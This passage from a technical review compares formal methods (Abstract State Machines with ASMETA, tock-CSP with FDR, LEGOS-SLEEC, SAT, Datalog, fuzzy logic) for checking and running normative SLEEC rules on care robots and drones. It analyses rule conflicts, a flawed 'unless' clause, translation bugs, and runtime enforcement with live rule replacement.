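MP1 excludes inconsistent updates. If two rules can fire together and write to the same function at the same arguments, they must write the same value. MP2 requires that the condition of a conditional without an "else" branch is true whenever the machine reaches it, because otherwise the model leaves the behaviour in some case unspecified. MP3 requires that every rule can fire at some point, and a rule that violates it is dead. The other four properties mainly detect superfluous parts, such as an assignment that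 never changes anything or a location that no rule reads.

The tool passes all this to the model checker. For Always(φ), the model checker tries to prove AG φ. For Sometime(φ), it tries to prove the opposite, AG ¬φ. The desired result is a counterexample, since that is a reachable state in which φ is true.

Arcaini and colleagues tried the method on 45 specifications. They had built 21 of these as benchmarks containing faults, and the tool found all the violations. Six models by master's students, with 172 rules in total, had 38 violations, including three of MP1. Arcaini and colleagues report that simulation had missed some inconsistencies. In 18 models from ASMETA's own repository, the tool found 29 violations, all of them superfluous elements. The students' models are the best evidence for using model review in addition to simulation, because nobody planted their faults, although six models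 are a small sample.

MP2 produces false alarms when applied to SLEEC rules. The last conditional in `r_SLEEC` has no "else" branch, and the machine reaches it whenever none of the earlier guards is true, including in every state where the triggering condition is false. So any rule whose trigger can be false violates the formula, even though the rule doesn't apply in those states. Adding `else skip` would remove the alarm without changing the robot's behaviour.

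The 2010 method for computing firing conditions covers parallel blocks, conditionals, loops and calls to other rules, but not the sequential block that a SLEEC model needs for its reset at the start of each step. De Sanctis and colleagues use model review on their models, so presumably either the current tool handles sequential blocks or they check the parallel part separately.

### Conflicts that someone has to declare

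MP1 cannot detect most conflicts between obligations, because the published encoding only sets obligations to true, so t1 and t2 never differ. Even a complete proof of MP1 therefore does not show whether the robot can fulfil all its obligations at once.

Suppose one rule requires the robot to open the door if a room is too warm, and another requires it to close the door if the patient wants privacy. For a patient who wants privacy in a warm room, the update set is:

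```
{ (outObligation, OPENDOOR, true), (outObligation, CLOSEDOOR, true) }
```

The set is consistent, and the machine sends both obligations to the robot. To catch the conflict, De Sanctis and colleagues add an invariant:

```
not (outObligation(id(openDoor)) and outObligation(id(closeDoor)))
```

The simulator stops when it reaches a state that violates an invariant, then reports the invariant and prints the update set. To check every reachable state, an engineer can give the same formula to the model checker with AG in front. Both checks can detect a conflict between two actions only if a person has declared that the actions exclude each other.

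The invariant about doors may be vacuous, because none of the nine rules in the published table requires the robot to open a door. S1 and S1b have it close the door, and S1 also has it ask for permission to keep the door open. Unless the full model uses `openDoor` to represent keeping the door open, the invariant cannot fail, so passing the check is uninformative. Arcaini and colleagues planned to look into detecting vacuous properties, but the seven meta-properties do not cover them.

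The table lists about 19 actions, which gives 171 pairs. Most pairs are obviously harmless, so checking them is tedious rather than difficult. A pair may be harmless in one situation and impossible in another. A robot can deliver one patient's meal and show another patient an exercise if both are in the same room, but probably not if they are on different floors. An invariant can include the situation, as long as the model has an input for it.

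One could also give the door a single output location with the values "open" and "closed". The two rules would then write different values to the same location, and both the simulator and MP1 would find the clash without an invariant. Someone still has to know that a door cannot be both open and closed, but they record this only once, when they choose the outputs, and the check then covers every later rule about the door. This seems the better design for actions that always exclude each other, though it would not help with the meal and the exercise.

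Prohibitions can disappear without warning. Under S3, the robot must not share a patient's data without the patient's consent. Suppose the hospital adds a rule that the robot must share data with an emergency doctor. If the model represents "do not share" by leaving the location for sharing unset, the new rule sets it to true and the robot shares the data. There is no clash, and an invariant about two obligations can't help because there is only one obligation. The prohibition needs its own output location before anyone can declare the conflict.

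### Two time limits for one action

Different time limits for the same action do collide, because they write to the same location of `outConstraint`. But the automatic check is too strict in some cases and too lax in another. The table assumes that an obligation without a time limit writes only to `outObligation`, which fits the description by De Sanctis and colleagues:

| First rule | Second rule | Can the robot obey both with one alert? | Inconsistent update? |
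|---|---|---|---|
| alert nurse after 10 minutes | alert nurse within 5 minutes | no | yes |
| alert nurse within 5 minutes | alert nurse within 10 minutes | yes | yes |
| alert nurse after 1 minute | alert nurse after 60 seconds | yes | yes |
| alert nurse now | alert nurse after 10 minutes | no | no |

In the first row, the machine tries to store both (AFTER, 10, MINUTE) and (WITHIN, 5, MINUTE), leaving out the fallback action, and the check correctly reports a contradiction. In the second row, an alert within five minutes satisfies both rules, so the looser deadline is merely redundant. In the third row, the rules mean the same thing, but the stored values differ.

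The last row shows the dangerous case. The first rule sets an obligation to alert the nurse. The second sets the same obligation, which is harmless, but adds a ten-minute delay. Together they produce a single duty to alert the nurse after ten minutes, even though the alert is urgent. No tool in ASMETA would report the problem unless an engineer had written a property to check for it. The present ruleset contains no such pair, but one could easily arise when someone adds a rule. If every immediate obligation had an explicit "no delay" value, the two rules would visibly clash.

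### Redundant rules

A redundant rule can pass all seven meta-properties. Suppose the rehabilitation centre adds a separate rule that the robot must alert the nurse whenever a patient is at risk of hypoglycaemia, and later adds another for patients who are at risk and asleep. Model review does not flag the later rule, although it is redundant, because it can fire, it writes the same value as the general rule, and it changes a location that the reset has just cleared.

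One can still test for redundancy with the model checker. Let g be the guard of the suspect rule, and let g1 to gk be the guards of the other rules that set the same obligation. If the obligation has no time limit, the rule is redundant when this formula is true:

```
Always( g → (g1 ∨ ... ∨ gk) )
```

This agrees with the definition in *Normative Requirements Operationalization with Large Language Models* (2024), under which a rule is redundant if the other rules logically imply it. If a rule has several obligations, each one has to be tested.

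Hedge clauses complicate redundancy checks because they both impose an obligation and switch off the clause before them. The last clause of S5 requires the robot to alert the nurse if the patient is in REM sleep and at risk. The general hypoglycaemia rule already requires this alert, so an engineer might delete the clause as redundant. But then the preceding clause would apply again, and the robot would have to both alert the nurse and let the patient sleep. A test for redundancy should therefore compare all the robot's obligations with and without the clause.

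In their Tokyo paper, Scandurra and colleagues use ASMETA to detect conflicts and redundancies. The abstract defines neither term and gives no procedure, example ruleset or results. The full 20-page paper is in the University of Bergamo's repository, but only the archive's managers can access the file. From the abstract alone, it is unclear whether the method finds conflicts that nobody has declared. In the longer paper on the care robot, people have to declare conflicts between obligations as invariants.

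*LEGOS-SLEEC* (2025), a paper on a logic-based checker, calls a rule situationally conflicting if some feasible situation that triggers it eventually leads to a conflict. This definition covers the whole ruleset, while a set of invariants covers only the pairs someone listed, so a clean result from checking invariants doesn't rule out conflicts outside those pairs.

### Rule S1 as printed

Rule S1 governs the start of a training session. In shortened form, the published table has:

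```
IF patient ready                THEN greet AND start session
UNLESS patient wants privacy    IN WHICH CASE greet AND close door AND start session
UNLESS room too warm            IN WHICH CASE ask permission to keep door open
UNLESS permission was not asked IN WHICH CASE do nothing
```

Take a patient who is ready, wants privacy and is in a room at 28 °C. The robot has not asked for anything yet. On the nested reading all four conditions are true, so the last clause applies and the robot does nothing. At the next step it still has not asked, so it does nothing again. The clause about asking has this guard:

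```
ready ∧ wantsPrivacy ∧ tooWarm ∧ permissionAsked
```

Read literally, the rule lets the robot ask for permission only if it has already asked, so it never asks. The patient therefore gets no greeting or training until the room cools down or they no longer care about privacy.

The two companion rules can never apply either, because both require that the robot has asked the patient. If the patient agrees to leave the door open, S1a has the robot greet the patient and start the session. If the patient does not agree and the room is too warm, S1b has the robot alert the nurse and close the door.

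The last-true reading is worse. At the start, "permission was not asked" is true for everybody, and it belongs to the last clause, so that clause overrides the rest of the rule. The robot would do nothing even for a patient in a cool room who doesn't mind an open door.

This is almost certainly not what De Sanctis and colleagues meant. They explain elsewhere that if the patient wants the door closed for privacy but the room is too warm, the robot asks before it acts. Deleting "not" from the last clause gives a sensible rule, in which the robot asks once and then leaves the matter to S1a and S1b. The last clause is also the only part of S1 without a note on the principles it serves, so somebody may have added it late.

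The printed rule is wrong. The same wording appears in GSSI Robotics' *Replication Package*, the web page that accompanies the software, so the error is not a typesetting slip in the paper. But the wording in both could have been copied from the same document, and the robot runs an AsmetaL file, where a programmer who understood the intention may have written the condition correctly. Whether the software is also at fault depends on whether the last condition in that file is `permissionAsked` or `not permissionAsked`.

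If the mistake is in the file, the standard checks could easily miss it. Suppose `permissionAsked` is a monitored function. The environment may then give it any value at any time, so random simulation will eventually produce a patient who is ready, wants privacy, is in a warm room and has somehow been asked already. In that state the robot asks for permission. Model review finds the same state and reports that the clause can fire, so MP3 is satisfied for S1, S1a and S1b. The 750 test cases that De Sanctis and colleagues ran also assign the conditions at random, so they could miss the mistake for the same reason.

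In reality this input depends on what the robot does. An engineer can put that into the model by making `permissionAsked` a controlled function that starts as false, and by changing it only when the robot asks:

```
rule r_askPermission =
  par
    r_setObligation[askPermission]
    permissionAsked := true
  endpar
```

A proof by induction shows that the clause is dead. In the initial state, `permissionAsked` is false. Whenever it is false, the guard for asking is also false, so the machine does not execute `r_askPermission` and `permissionAsked` stays false in the next state. It is therefore false in every reachable state. A model checker would prove this automatically, and model review would report violations of MP3 for the third clause of S1 and for both companion rules.

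The same change causes no alarm for S2, which depends on whether the robot has already encouraged the patient. The robot can encourage the patient while the stored value is false, which makes the value true, so the next clause can then apply.

With the word "not" deleted, S1 runs as intended, but the more realistic model reveals another problem. The patient needs a few seconds to answer. If the software represents the answer as a yes-or-no input that starts as "no", the conditions of S1b are true as soon as the robot asks, and it alerts the nurse and closes the door before the patient has answered. The model needs a third value for "no answer yet", or it should count the question as asked only once the answer has arrived. `permissionAsked` must also be reset to false before the next session. Otherwise the robot will not ask on the next warm day, and S1a or S1b will act on an old answer.

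## What other formal methods find in the same rules

An Abstract State Machine (ASM) reports a conflict between two different actions only if someone has declared them mutually exclusive. It also stores time limits without checking whether the robot can meet them. Researchers have translated SLEEC rules into several other formalisms, some of which handle one or both of these limitations better. Those usually take more computing time, and most of the translations do not run on a robot.

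### Conflicts that build up over time

SLEEC-TK is a toolkit built around tock-CSP, the process algebra that Getir Yaman and colleagues used for the drone rules. Each rule becomes a process that waits for its trigger, then allows only behaviour that fits the required response, and then waits again. The model checker FDR searches through everything these processes can do.

To look for a conflict, SLEEC-TK combines two rules, makes them agree on every event they share, and gives both the same sensor values. The rules are free of conflict if, whatever has happened so far, some event other than the passing of time is still possible. Take these two rules for the drone:

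```
RuleA   when BatteryCritical and temperature < 25 then GoHome within 1 minute
Rule3   when SoundAlarm then not GoHome within 5 minutes
```

FDR finds a sequence of events that leads to a dead end. The battery becomes critical at 20 °C. Thirteen seconds later the drone sounds its alarm, so Rule3 forbids it to fly home for five minutes. After another 47 seconds RuleA's one-minute deadline expires, and the drone can neither fly home nor wait any longer.

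The published ASM encoding could easily miss this. It recomputes the obligations at every step, so if the battery signal and the alarm are brief events, no single state contains both the duty and the ban. An engineer could add a clock and some memory to the model and then find the same sequence with a model checker, but that would mean rebuilding by hand what tock-CSP already provides.

Tock-CSP also handles different deadlines for the same action better than the ASM, which rejects any two that differ. One drone rule requires an alarm when the camera starts near a person, and another requires the same alarm within two seconds. FDR shows that the first rule is redundant, because any drone that obeys the second also obeys the first.

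Some conflicts between different actions can be detected without any declaration. Getir Yaman and colleagues give two rules, both triggered by a critical battery. With a person nearby at 33 °C, one requires the drone to go home and the other requires it to sound the alarm. In tock-CSP, a rule that is waiting for one of its responses blocks the other responses it mentions, so neither event can happen and the tool reports a conflict. A real drone could probably sound an alarm on its way home, so this may be a false positive.

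SLEEC-TK would still miss the conflict between opening and closing a patient's door. The two rules share no response, and SLEEC-TK doesn't compare rules without common events. Even a common trigger would not reveal the conflict, because opening and closing are unrelated events in the model.

### One pair of rules, two reports

Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues (2026), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents*, apply two checkers to one small ruleset. The robot helps a person with mild cognitive and physical impairments at home. Two of its rules are about calling for help. In shortened form they are:

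```
R2   smoke alarm goes off    →  call for help within 2 minutes
R3   person is on the floor  →  call for help within 4 minutes
     but if the person does not agree  →  no call for 4 minutes
```

The process-algebra checker reports a conflict between R2 and R3. If the person falls and does not agree to a call, R3 forbids one for four minutes. If the smoke detector then goes off, R2 requires a call within two minutes.

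Calinescu and colleagues say that this happens if the smoke alarm goes off within three minutes of the fall, but under the printed rules the limit is about two. If the alarm goes off two and a half minutes after the fall, the robot has until four and a half minutes to call, and the ban ends at four, so it can still call in time. Their explanation also mentions a three-minute ban, while the printed rule has four minutes, so they may have changed the rule or the explanation without updating the other.

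They resolve the conflict by shortening the ban to one minute. This works, as would any ban shorter than two minutes, but after that minute the rule no longer stops the robot from calling for help against the person's wishes. An exception for smoke would have removed the conflict and kept the longer ban for ordinary falls.

LEGOS-SLEEC, the logic-based checker, finds a different fault in the same rules, which Calinescu and colleagues call over-restrictiveness. An unconscious person cannot agree to the call, so R3 forbids it for the people who most need it. The ban ends after four minutes, so this is a fault only if the robot should get help sooner. The revised rule applies the ban only if the person is responsive, so the robot needs a new ability to check for a response, such as by asking "Are you okay?" and recognising whether the person reacts.

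LEGOS-SLEEC can expose this fault because it checks the whole ruleset against statements of what the robot must be able to do, but someone first has to write down that the robot should get help for an unresponsive person. Comparing R3 with R2 could not have exposed the fault, because R3 is wrong by itself. LEGOS-SLEEC also checks for conflicts, and its definition of a conflict seems to cover the one between R2 and R3, so it should find both faults.

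LEGOS-SLEEC reports which rules conflict and in what situation. *Operationalizing Human Values in the Requirements Engineering Process of Ethics-Aware Autonomous Systems* (Silva Junior, Marsso and colleagues, 2026) applies it to a network of body sensors that monitors a patient's health. One rule stops outdoor tracking when the patient switches to partial consent, while another requires tracking within 300 seconds of its start. LEGOS-SLEEC listed both rules as the cause of the conflict.

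A checker can show that two rules conflict but not which one should be removed, so two requirements engineers and the engineer of the sensor system discussed what to do. They agreed to anonymise the data and change how the sensors transmit it, and they removed the restriction on outdoor tracking. The ruleset became consistent but lost a rule that protected the patient's choice, and no patient took part in the discussion.

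### Case studies and running times

Getir Yaman and colleagues tested SLEEC-TK on rules for the firefighting drone and for a robot that helps people dress. Five experts with backgrounds in law, ethics, psychology and engineering wrote 13 of the drone's rules and 14 of the dressing robot's. The researchers added the rest.

| | Drone | Dressing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | 17 | 21 |
| Conflicts | 8 | 3 |
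| Redundancies | 22 | 6 |
| Rules left after repair | 9 | 16 |
| Rules used to check the robot's design | 2 | 5 |
| Rules the design violated | 1 | 1 |

The experts accepted every reported conflict and redundancy as genuine, though some were fairly mundane. The conflicts in the dressing robot's rules arose because different experts had written the same rule using different names for the robot's capabilities.

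The last two rows concern checking a robot's software design against the rules, which the published ASM work does not offer. Engineers can describe the control software in RoboChart, a notation based on state-machine diagrams, and a tool translates the diagrams into tock-CSP. FDR then checks whether the design can ever produce a sequence of events that a rule forbids. The ASM contains the rules but not the robot's mission software, so checking it cannot show whether that software obeys them.

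The drone's design failed because the drone always flies home when its battery is critical, while one rule requires it to sound the alarm instead if someone is nearby and the temperature is very high. The dressing robot's design failed because two time limits can conflict. Its designers had given it one minute to call support after a fall, but if the user abandons dressing, another rule allows two minutes for agreeing to try again before the robot calls support. When both happen together, the robot cannot call support within one minute without breaking the second rule. An expert decided that one minute was too strict, so the design had to change.

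Checking the designs took 14 seconds for the drone and 863 seconds for the dressing robot. Checking the rules against each other took longer. The 21 rules form 210 pairs, but only 49 of these needed analysis because the others had no capabilities in common. The largest totals for any of the rulesets tested, on a server with 2 TB of memory, were:

| Deadlines | Longest time for conflict and redundancy checks |
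|---|---|
| as written | about 38 minutes |
| doubled | about 92 minutes |
| four times as long | about 5 hours 19 minutes |
| eight times as long | redundancy check unfinished after 6 hours |

Deadlines matter so much because the model advances one second at a time and lets the sensor values change at each step. Getir Yaman and colleagues point out that a coarser unit of time would help, but their tool did not yet choose one automatically. These analysis times are acceptable before deployment, but they are too long for repeating the full analysis while a robot waits for an answer. The ASM avoids this delay only because it does not model time.

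### Bugs in a translation

LEGOS-SLEEC translates rules into first-order logic, with an object for every event that happens. A rule about falls becomes a statement that for every fall there is a call for help at most four minutes later. The number of events to consider isn't known in advance, so the underlying solver, LEGOS, starts with a limited set of objects and builds two versions of the problem, one too lenient and one too strict. The original problem has no solution if the lenient version has none, and it has a solution if the strict version has one. If neither is the case, LEGOS adds objects and repeats the process.

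*Solving Set Constraints with Comprehensions and Bounded Quantifiers* (Mohamed, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compares LEGOS with two general-purpose solvers, z3 and cvc5, on 1,362 problems generated from SLEEC rules. LEGOS solved all of them within the 20-second limit. A standard encoding in z3 solved 440, and a new encoding in cvc5 solved 1,327. The new encoding expresses statements about "every" event as operations on finite sets, and it was faster than LEGOS on the problems it could solve.

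The comparison had a more important result. While developing the new encodings, Mohamed and colleagues found several soundness bugs in the existing first-order encoding of SLEEC rules. A soundness bug can make a checker give a wrong answer, for instance by declaring a faulty ruleset consistent. One of the bugs came to light because the old encoding and cvc5 disagreed about whether a formula had a solution. The cause was a name collision between variables. An invented example shows how such a collision can do harm:

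```
intended:   for every fall at time t, there is a call at time s with t ≤ s ≤ t + 4
collision:  for every fall at time t, there is a call at time t with t ≤ t ≤ t + 4
```

In the second line, the inner `t` hides the outer one. This makes the time condition always true, so one call at any time, even before the fall, satisfies the rule for every fall. The solver can then give the wrong answer even if its reasoning is correct, because the formula doesn't express the intended rule.

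The developers had to correct both the SLEEC encoding and cvc5 several times. Mohamed and colleagues don't say whether the bugs affected any published analysis. Two of the group, Nick Feng and Marsha Chechik, had also worked on LEGOS, so they were not outsiders exposing a rival's mistakes.

A translation is software and needs testing, and comparing two independent translations is a good way to test it. Getir Yaman and colleagues tested their tock-CSP translation with examples covering every construct in the language and inspected the results, which is useful but depends on someone recognising a wrong answer. With a comparison, a difference between the two results is enough to show a problem. Applied to the ASM translation, it would expose the two readings of "unless", since tock-CSP and the ASM give different results for the drone in a hot, empty street. It would miss any mistake that both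 translations share.

### Logic without a clock

The translation by Troquard and colleagues into classical logic, with its nested reading of "unless", makes SLEEC rules accessible to SAT solvers. A SAT solver takes a formula with true-or-false variables and looks for values that make it true. Suppose the formula contains these parts:

```
warm → open
privacy → close
not (open and close)
warm and privacy
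```

No values satisfy all four lines, so the rules conflict in a warm room whose occupant wants privacy. The solver checks all the rules together, but it needs the same declaration as the ASM, because without the third line it would find a solution in which the door is both open and closed. The formulas also do not represent time, so they cannot express the drone's conflict after 60 seconds.

Datalog, a logic programming language, starts from known facts and derives everything that follows. Mirani, in *Towards Incorporating Normative Requirements In Autonomous Systems Using Datalog*, used it in an extension of FRET, a NASA tool for writing and formalising requirements. The user enters a SLEEC rule, and the extension produces a formula in temporal logic and a Datalog program. For a rule that requires the robot to call support above 30 °C, the program contains two lines like these:

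```
callSupport() :- temperature(t), t > 30.
violation_of_callSupport() :- callSupport(), !observed_callSupport().
```

The first line infers from the sensor data what the robot is obliged to do. The second monitors the robot and reports a violation if the obligation applies but no call has been observed.

The monitor does not allow for delay. If the robot needs ten seconds to make the call, the monitor reports a violation in the meantime, although the robot is doing what it should. Mirani acknowledges that obligations take effect immediately and leaves time limits to future work. The paper claims good performance but gives no running times and describes no trial on a robot.

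### Conditions that hold by degree

All these methods need a yes-or-no answer to questions such as whether a person is "highly distressed". In *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, Assadi and Inverardi (2026) use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. They apply it to the nursing-home rule about curtains, which they rewrite with if-then-else because they consider "unless" ambiguous.

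The robot measures the user's blood pressure, heart rate and body temperature and also considers their age. A heart rate, for example, can be partly "medium" and partly "high". Each fuzzy rule combines four such descriptions into a distress level Dᵢ, which is 0.2 for low, 0.5 for medium or 0.8 for high. The rule's weight wᵢ is the smallest of the four degrees to which its descriptions fit. The overall score is the weighted average:

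```
D* = (D1·w1 + D2·w2 + ...) / (w1 + w2 + ...)
```

In the example, the score is 0.635, which is above the chosen threshold of 0.6, so the robot treats the user as highly distressed and opens the curtains even though the user is undressed.

The threshold deserves more scrutiny than the arithmetic. Assadi and Inverardi justify it with a graph in which the "high" region dominates above 0.6. But if only medium and high rules apply, their formula gives 0.6 with a third of the weight on high and 0.635 with 45%, so medium can still outweigh high above the threshold. A lower threshold favours the user's wish to have the curtains open, and a higher one favours their privacy, so choosing the number is an ethical decision. The paper reports no user tests that could support 0.6 over, say, 0.7.

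Fuzzy logic is therefore better seen as a possible source of inputs for the ASM than as an alternative to it. The fuzzy calculation ends in a yes or no, which an ASM could read as a monitored function. This would at least make explicit a threshold that is hidden inside a sensor program in other models.

### What each method runs

De Sanctis and colleagues argue for ASMs partly because, they say, earlier work on SLEEC rules did not cover executing them. This is broadly true of the main checkers. LEGOS-SLEEC analyses rules before deployment, and Getir Yaman and colleagues list checking a robot's decisions at run time as future work. *The SLEEC Framework for Normative Requirements Engineering* (Ribeiro, Calinescu and Cavalcanti, 2026) still describes a process that ends with verifying a software design.

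However, according to Calinescu and colleagues, existing tools can translate a verified RoboChart design into code for simulation or deployment. The robot then runs software that should obey the rules, but it does not execute the rules themselves. If a hospital changes a rule, engineers have to check the design again and perhaps alter it. Calinescu and colleagues also describe rules acting as "guardrails" on a running robot, but they report no experiment with them.

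Mirani's work is a clearer exception. It appeared in 2025, before the ASM papers, and its Datalog programs execute SLEEC rules to infer obligations and detect violations. It lacks time limits and a connection to a real robot. The claim by De Sanctis and colleagues is therefore too broad if "execution" means running the rules, but reasonable if it means enforcing them on a robot.

Casadei, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026) go further towards running the rules on a robot in *Leveraging Context-Oriented Programming to Implement Normative Rules in Autonomous Systems*. They presented their system, CO-SLEEC, in May 2026, a month after the ASM process, and the two projects share some authors. CO-SLEEC works within ROS, a widely used software framework for robots. A developer writes a default behaviour for each rule and a variant for each hedge clause. While the robot runs, one component watches the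 conditions and another activates the matching variant, which the robot executes when the trigger occurs.

This design outputs a behaviour, such as opening the curtains, whereas the ASM outputs a label that other software must turn into action. However, the design's rule form has no time limits. The three-page paper contains no experiment and doesn't explain what happens if two rules select behaviours that the robot cannot carry out together.

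Both executable alternatives repeat the confusion about "unless". Casadei and colleagues write that the last clause whose condition holds is active, but their formula uses the nested reading. In their version of the curtain rule, the clause for a highly distressed user requires the robot to warn the user and open the curtains. If that user is dressed, the robot must give the warning according to the explanation, but according to the formula it follows the default and opens the curtains without one. Mirani chooses the grouping that gives the last clause priority, but then prints the nested formula. Mirani calls the two groupings computationally equivalent. They may take the same effort to compute, but they produce different obligations.

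| Method | Time limits | Conflicts | Checks a robot design | What runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASM with ASMETA | stored as labels | whole ruleset, mostly for declared exclusions | no | the rule model, alongside the robot |
| tock-CSP with FDR | counted step by step | pair by pair | yes, in RoboChart | code generated from the design |
| LEGOS-SLEEC | part of the formulas | whole ruleset | no | nothing on the robot |
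| Classical logic with a SAT solver | none | whole ruleset, with declared exclusions | no | nothing on the robot |
| FRET with Datalog | none | no check described | no | a program that infers obligations and reports violations |
| CO-SLEEC | none | no check described | no | a ROS module that selects behaviours |
| Fuzzy logic | none | no check described | no | an algorithm that scores conditions |

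A development team could combine these strengths by checking its rules with SLEEC-TK and LEGOS-SLEEC and then running them as an ASM. But SLEEC-TK checks the last-true reading and the ASM runs the nested one, so the team would first have to rewrite every rule on which the readings differ. Otherwise, if FDR found no errors, that result would apply to a different ruleset from the one the robot runs.

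## Running the model alongside a robot

A checked Abstract State Machine (ASM) can affect a robot only if other software feeds it sensor data, runs it at the right moments and turns its output into speech or movement. De Sanctis and colleagues took much of the design for this software from earlier work on safety, in which ASMs ran alongside a pill dispenser and a ventilator.

### Earlier work on safety

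In *Exploring the Concept of Abstract State Machines for System Runtime Enforcement* (2020), Riccobene and Scandurra suggested running an ASM in step with a live system for runtime enforcement, in which a program watches a system and intervenes to keep it within a specification. They suggested this because engineers cannot reproduce every real situation before a system goes into use. They called the idea ASM@run.time and described it as work in progress.

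Checking a system while it runs is also easier in one respect, as Arcaini, Bombarda and colleagues explain in *The ASMETA Approach to Safety Assurance of Software Systems* (2021). Before deployment, an analysis has to cover every value an input might take. At run time each input has one actual value, so only the current state needs checking. The paper describes a simulator that executes an ASM alongside the real system. If a step violates an invariant or produces an inconsistent update, the simulator returns the model to its last safe state. This undoes only the change to the model, so to prevent harm the software has to run the model before the real system acts.

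In *A Runtime Safety Enforcement Approach by Monitoring and Adaptation* (2021), Bonfanti, Riccobene and Scandurra turned the idea into reusable software components. Bonfanti, Riccobene and Scandurra (2025), in *A component framework for the runtime enforcement of safety properties*, describe the full framework, which first appeared in 2023. It supports two kinds of enforcement:

- Black-box enforcement checks only what goes into and comes out of a system, and blocks or alters anything unsafe. For example, it keeps the ventilator from starting if someone enters a limit on breathing pauses outside the range of 10 to 60 seconds.
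- Grey-box enforcement also reads selected internal data and can change the system's settings. If a patient who has been breathing independently pauses for longer than the limit, it switches the ventilator to a mode in which the machine controls the breathing.

A grey-box rule has this form:

```
if not α then
  if ρ then enforcement plan
```

Here α is a safety assertion, such as "the patient is breathing". ρ is an enforceability condition, which should guarantee that the plan can make the system safe again. When a patient misses a pill, for instance, the enforcer reschedules it only if enough time remains before the next medicine.

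The other examples use ρ more loosely. For the ventilator, ρ is always true because the patient could die if nothing is done. That justifies trying the plan but doesn't guarantee that it will work. For a pill taken late, ρ checks whether the delay brings two medicines too close together, but not whether the plan can solve that problem. In the example, a patient takes a pill at 6:16 instead of 6:00, and the next medicine is due at 12:10. If the two had to be six hours apart (a figure assumed here), the delay would leave only five hours and 54 minutes, and the enforcer would skip the next pill.

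### The MAPE-K loop

Bonfanti and colleagues organise grey-box enforcement as a MAPE-K loop (Monitor, Analyse, Plan and Execute, over shared Knowledge), a common pattern for software that manages another system. On the ventilator, the Monitor step reads the phase of breathing, Analyse finds that the pause is too long, Plan selects a change of mode, and Execute makes the change. The Knowledge includes the ASM and the latest data.

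SLEEC@run.time divides the same loop among three components, called the Monitor, the Enforcer and the Executor. The Enforcer does both the analysis and the planning by executing one step of the ASM.

Suppose the patient in the rehabilitation centre stops after six of ten repetitions. The software then does the following:

1. The Monitor's Probe module gets the camera's results from the robot's own software.
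2. The Monitor's Condition Processor compares the six repetitions with the training plan. It sets `userExercising` to false and `fewerExerciseRepetitions` to true.
3. The Monitor publishes these conditions on a message channel, where the Enforcer picks them up.
4. The Enforcer sends a request to the `/step` address of the ASMETA server, the program that holds and executes the ASM.
5. The server executes one step, which sets the location for encouraging the patient to true.
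6. The Enforcer receives the obligation, along with any delay, deadline or fallback, and publishes it on another channel.
7. The Executor translates the obligation into tasks, such as speaking a sentence, and requests them through the robot's interfaces.
8. The robot's behaviour manager, which plans tasks and passes them to the programs that perform them, overrides its earlier plans and has the robot carry out the new tasks.

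The Executor never controls a motor directly. According to GSSI Robotics, the components can also run separately with a real robot. In their experiments, De Sanctis and colleagues ran the enforcement software on a workstation connected to the robot by WiFi.

### Timing and interruptions

The Enforcer requests a step whenever any condition changes, which can cause problems if related changes arrive separately. Suppose the Monitor reports that the patient has stopped and, a moment later, that they have done too few repetitions. In the first step, the inputs describe a patient who has finished the set, so the model requires the robot to show the next exercise after a minute. The second step requires the robot to encourage the patient instead, but the Executor has already received the first obligation. The Monitor could avoid this by sending related conditions in one message.

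The passage of time alone does not start a step, so the Executor has to alert the nurse without the model's help when the five minutes for waking a patient run out.

The robot also can't always switch tasks immediately. De Sanctis and colleagues require it to be in a quiescent state first, a stable state in which its behaviour can change safely. A robot that is handing over a tray should finish or put the tray down before it turns to something else. This is sensible, but the ASM doesn't model the time needed to reach that state, so an obligation can be out of date by the time the robot starts on it.

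The override in step 8 applies to tasks that the behaviour manager has already planned. If the planner replans a second later, it should not put the old task back at the top of the list. De Sanctis and colleagues leave fault recovery and mission replanning to the robot's own software, so the robot's developers have to decide how these rank against an obligation. They would probably rank avoiding a collision above greeting a patient in the right language.

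If the WiFi connection fails, no obligations reach the robot, and De Sanctis and colleagues describe no fallback. In the older framework, if the model takes too long, the software stops waiting and enforces nothing. A care robot that did the same would carry on with its mission as if no rule applied. It would be safer for the robot to keep a few simple defaults on board, such as pausing and calling a member of staff.

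### Replacing the rules while the robot runs

To change a ruleset, the experts revise the written rules, and a compiler or a programmer produces a new AsmetaL file. Software then uploads this file to the ASMETA server's `/upload-model` address. The robot does not have to stop, and the next step can use the new rules.

This goes further than the older framework, in which users could add, change or delete invariants but not enforcement rules while the system was running. Bonfanti and colleagues called live changes to the rules an open challenge. The simulator that Arcaini and colleagues describe also changes an invariant only between steps, and rejects a new one if the current state violates it. The model then continues from its current state.

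SLEEC@run.time replaces the whole model, which avoids the difficulty of editing rules in place. But a newly uploaded ASM presumably starts from its own initial state. Suppose the old model had stored that a patient was fasting before a blood test. Unless someone transfers that value, the robot will start reminding the patient to eat. Conditions that the Monitor supplies are not lost this way, because the Monitor keeps running.

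De Sanctis and colleagues say the replacement is transparent to the enforcement software. This holds only if the new rules use the same conditions and obligations as the old ones. A rule about emergency doctors needs an input that identifies them, so somebody has to extend the Monitor. If a rule adds a new obligation, the Executor needs a way to translate it into tasks. Bonfanti and colleagues acknowledge that new requirements may change these interfaces.

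Before uploading a new model, the developers should recheck at least the following:

- **The whole ruleset.** A new rule can conflict with an old one that nobody has touched. If it introduces new actions, someone also has to declare which of them exclude each other.
- **Expected behaviour.** They should rerun the old scenarios and have the people who know the setting approve any changed results. If someone lowers the limit for a warm room from 26 °C to 24 °C, for instance, the model may pass every formal check, but the robot will interrupt more training sessions.
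- **The connections.** Every condition needs a source in the Monitor, and every obligation needs tasks in the Executor.
- **Unfinished business.** The robot may still be carrying out an obligation, or waiting for a timer to expire, under a rule that no longer exists.

The papers require only part of this, and not very firmly. In the process that De Sanctis and colleagues presented at the conference, revised rules go back to the formal specification and analysis phase as well as to the running system. The longer paper also describes using a model once engineers have validated and verified it. But neither paper states that a new version must pass its checks before it is uploaded, and neither describes a server that would refuse an unchecked file. The simulator automatically refuses an invariant that is already violated, but this is a much smaller safeguard. A similar automatic check on uploads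 would be easy to build. For example, the server could accept only files that carry a record of a successful analysis.

This would matter more if replacement became routine. The longer paper suggests that rulesets could be adapted to individual users' values and preferences, although the conference paper says that SLEEC rules do not encode individual preferences. A robot that visits twenty patients a day could then change its rules twenty times. The developers could check each ruleset in advance, but they would also have to make sure the robot loads the right one for each patient.

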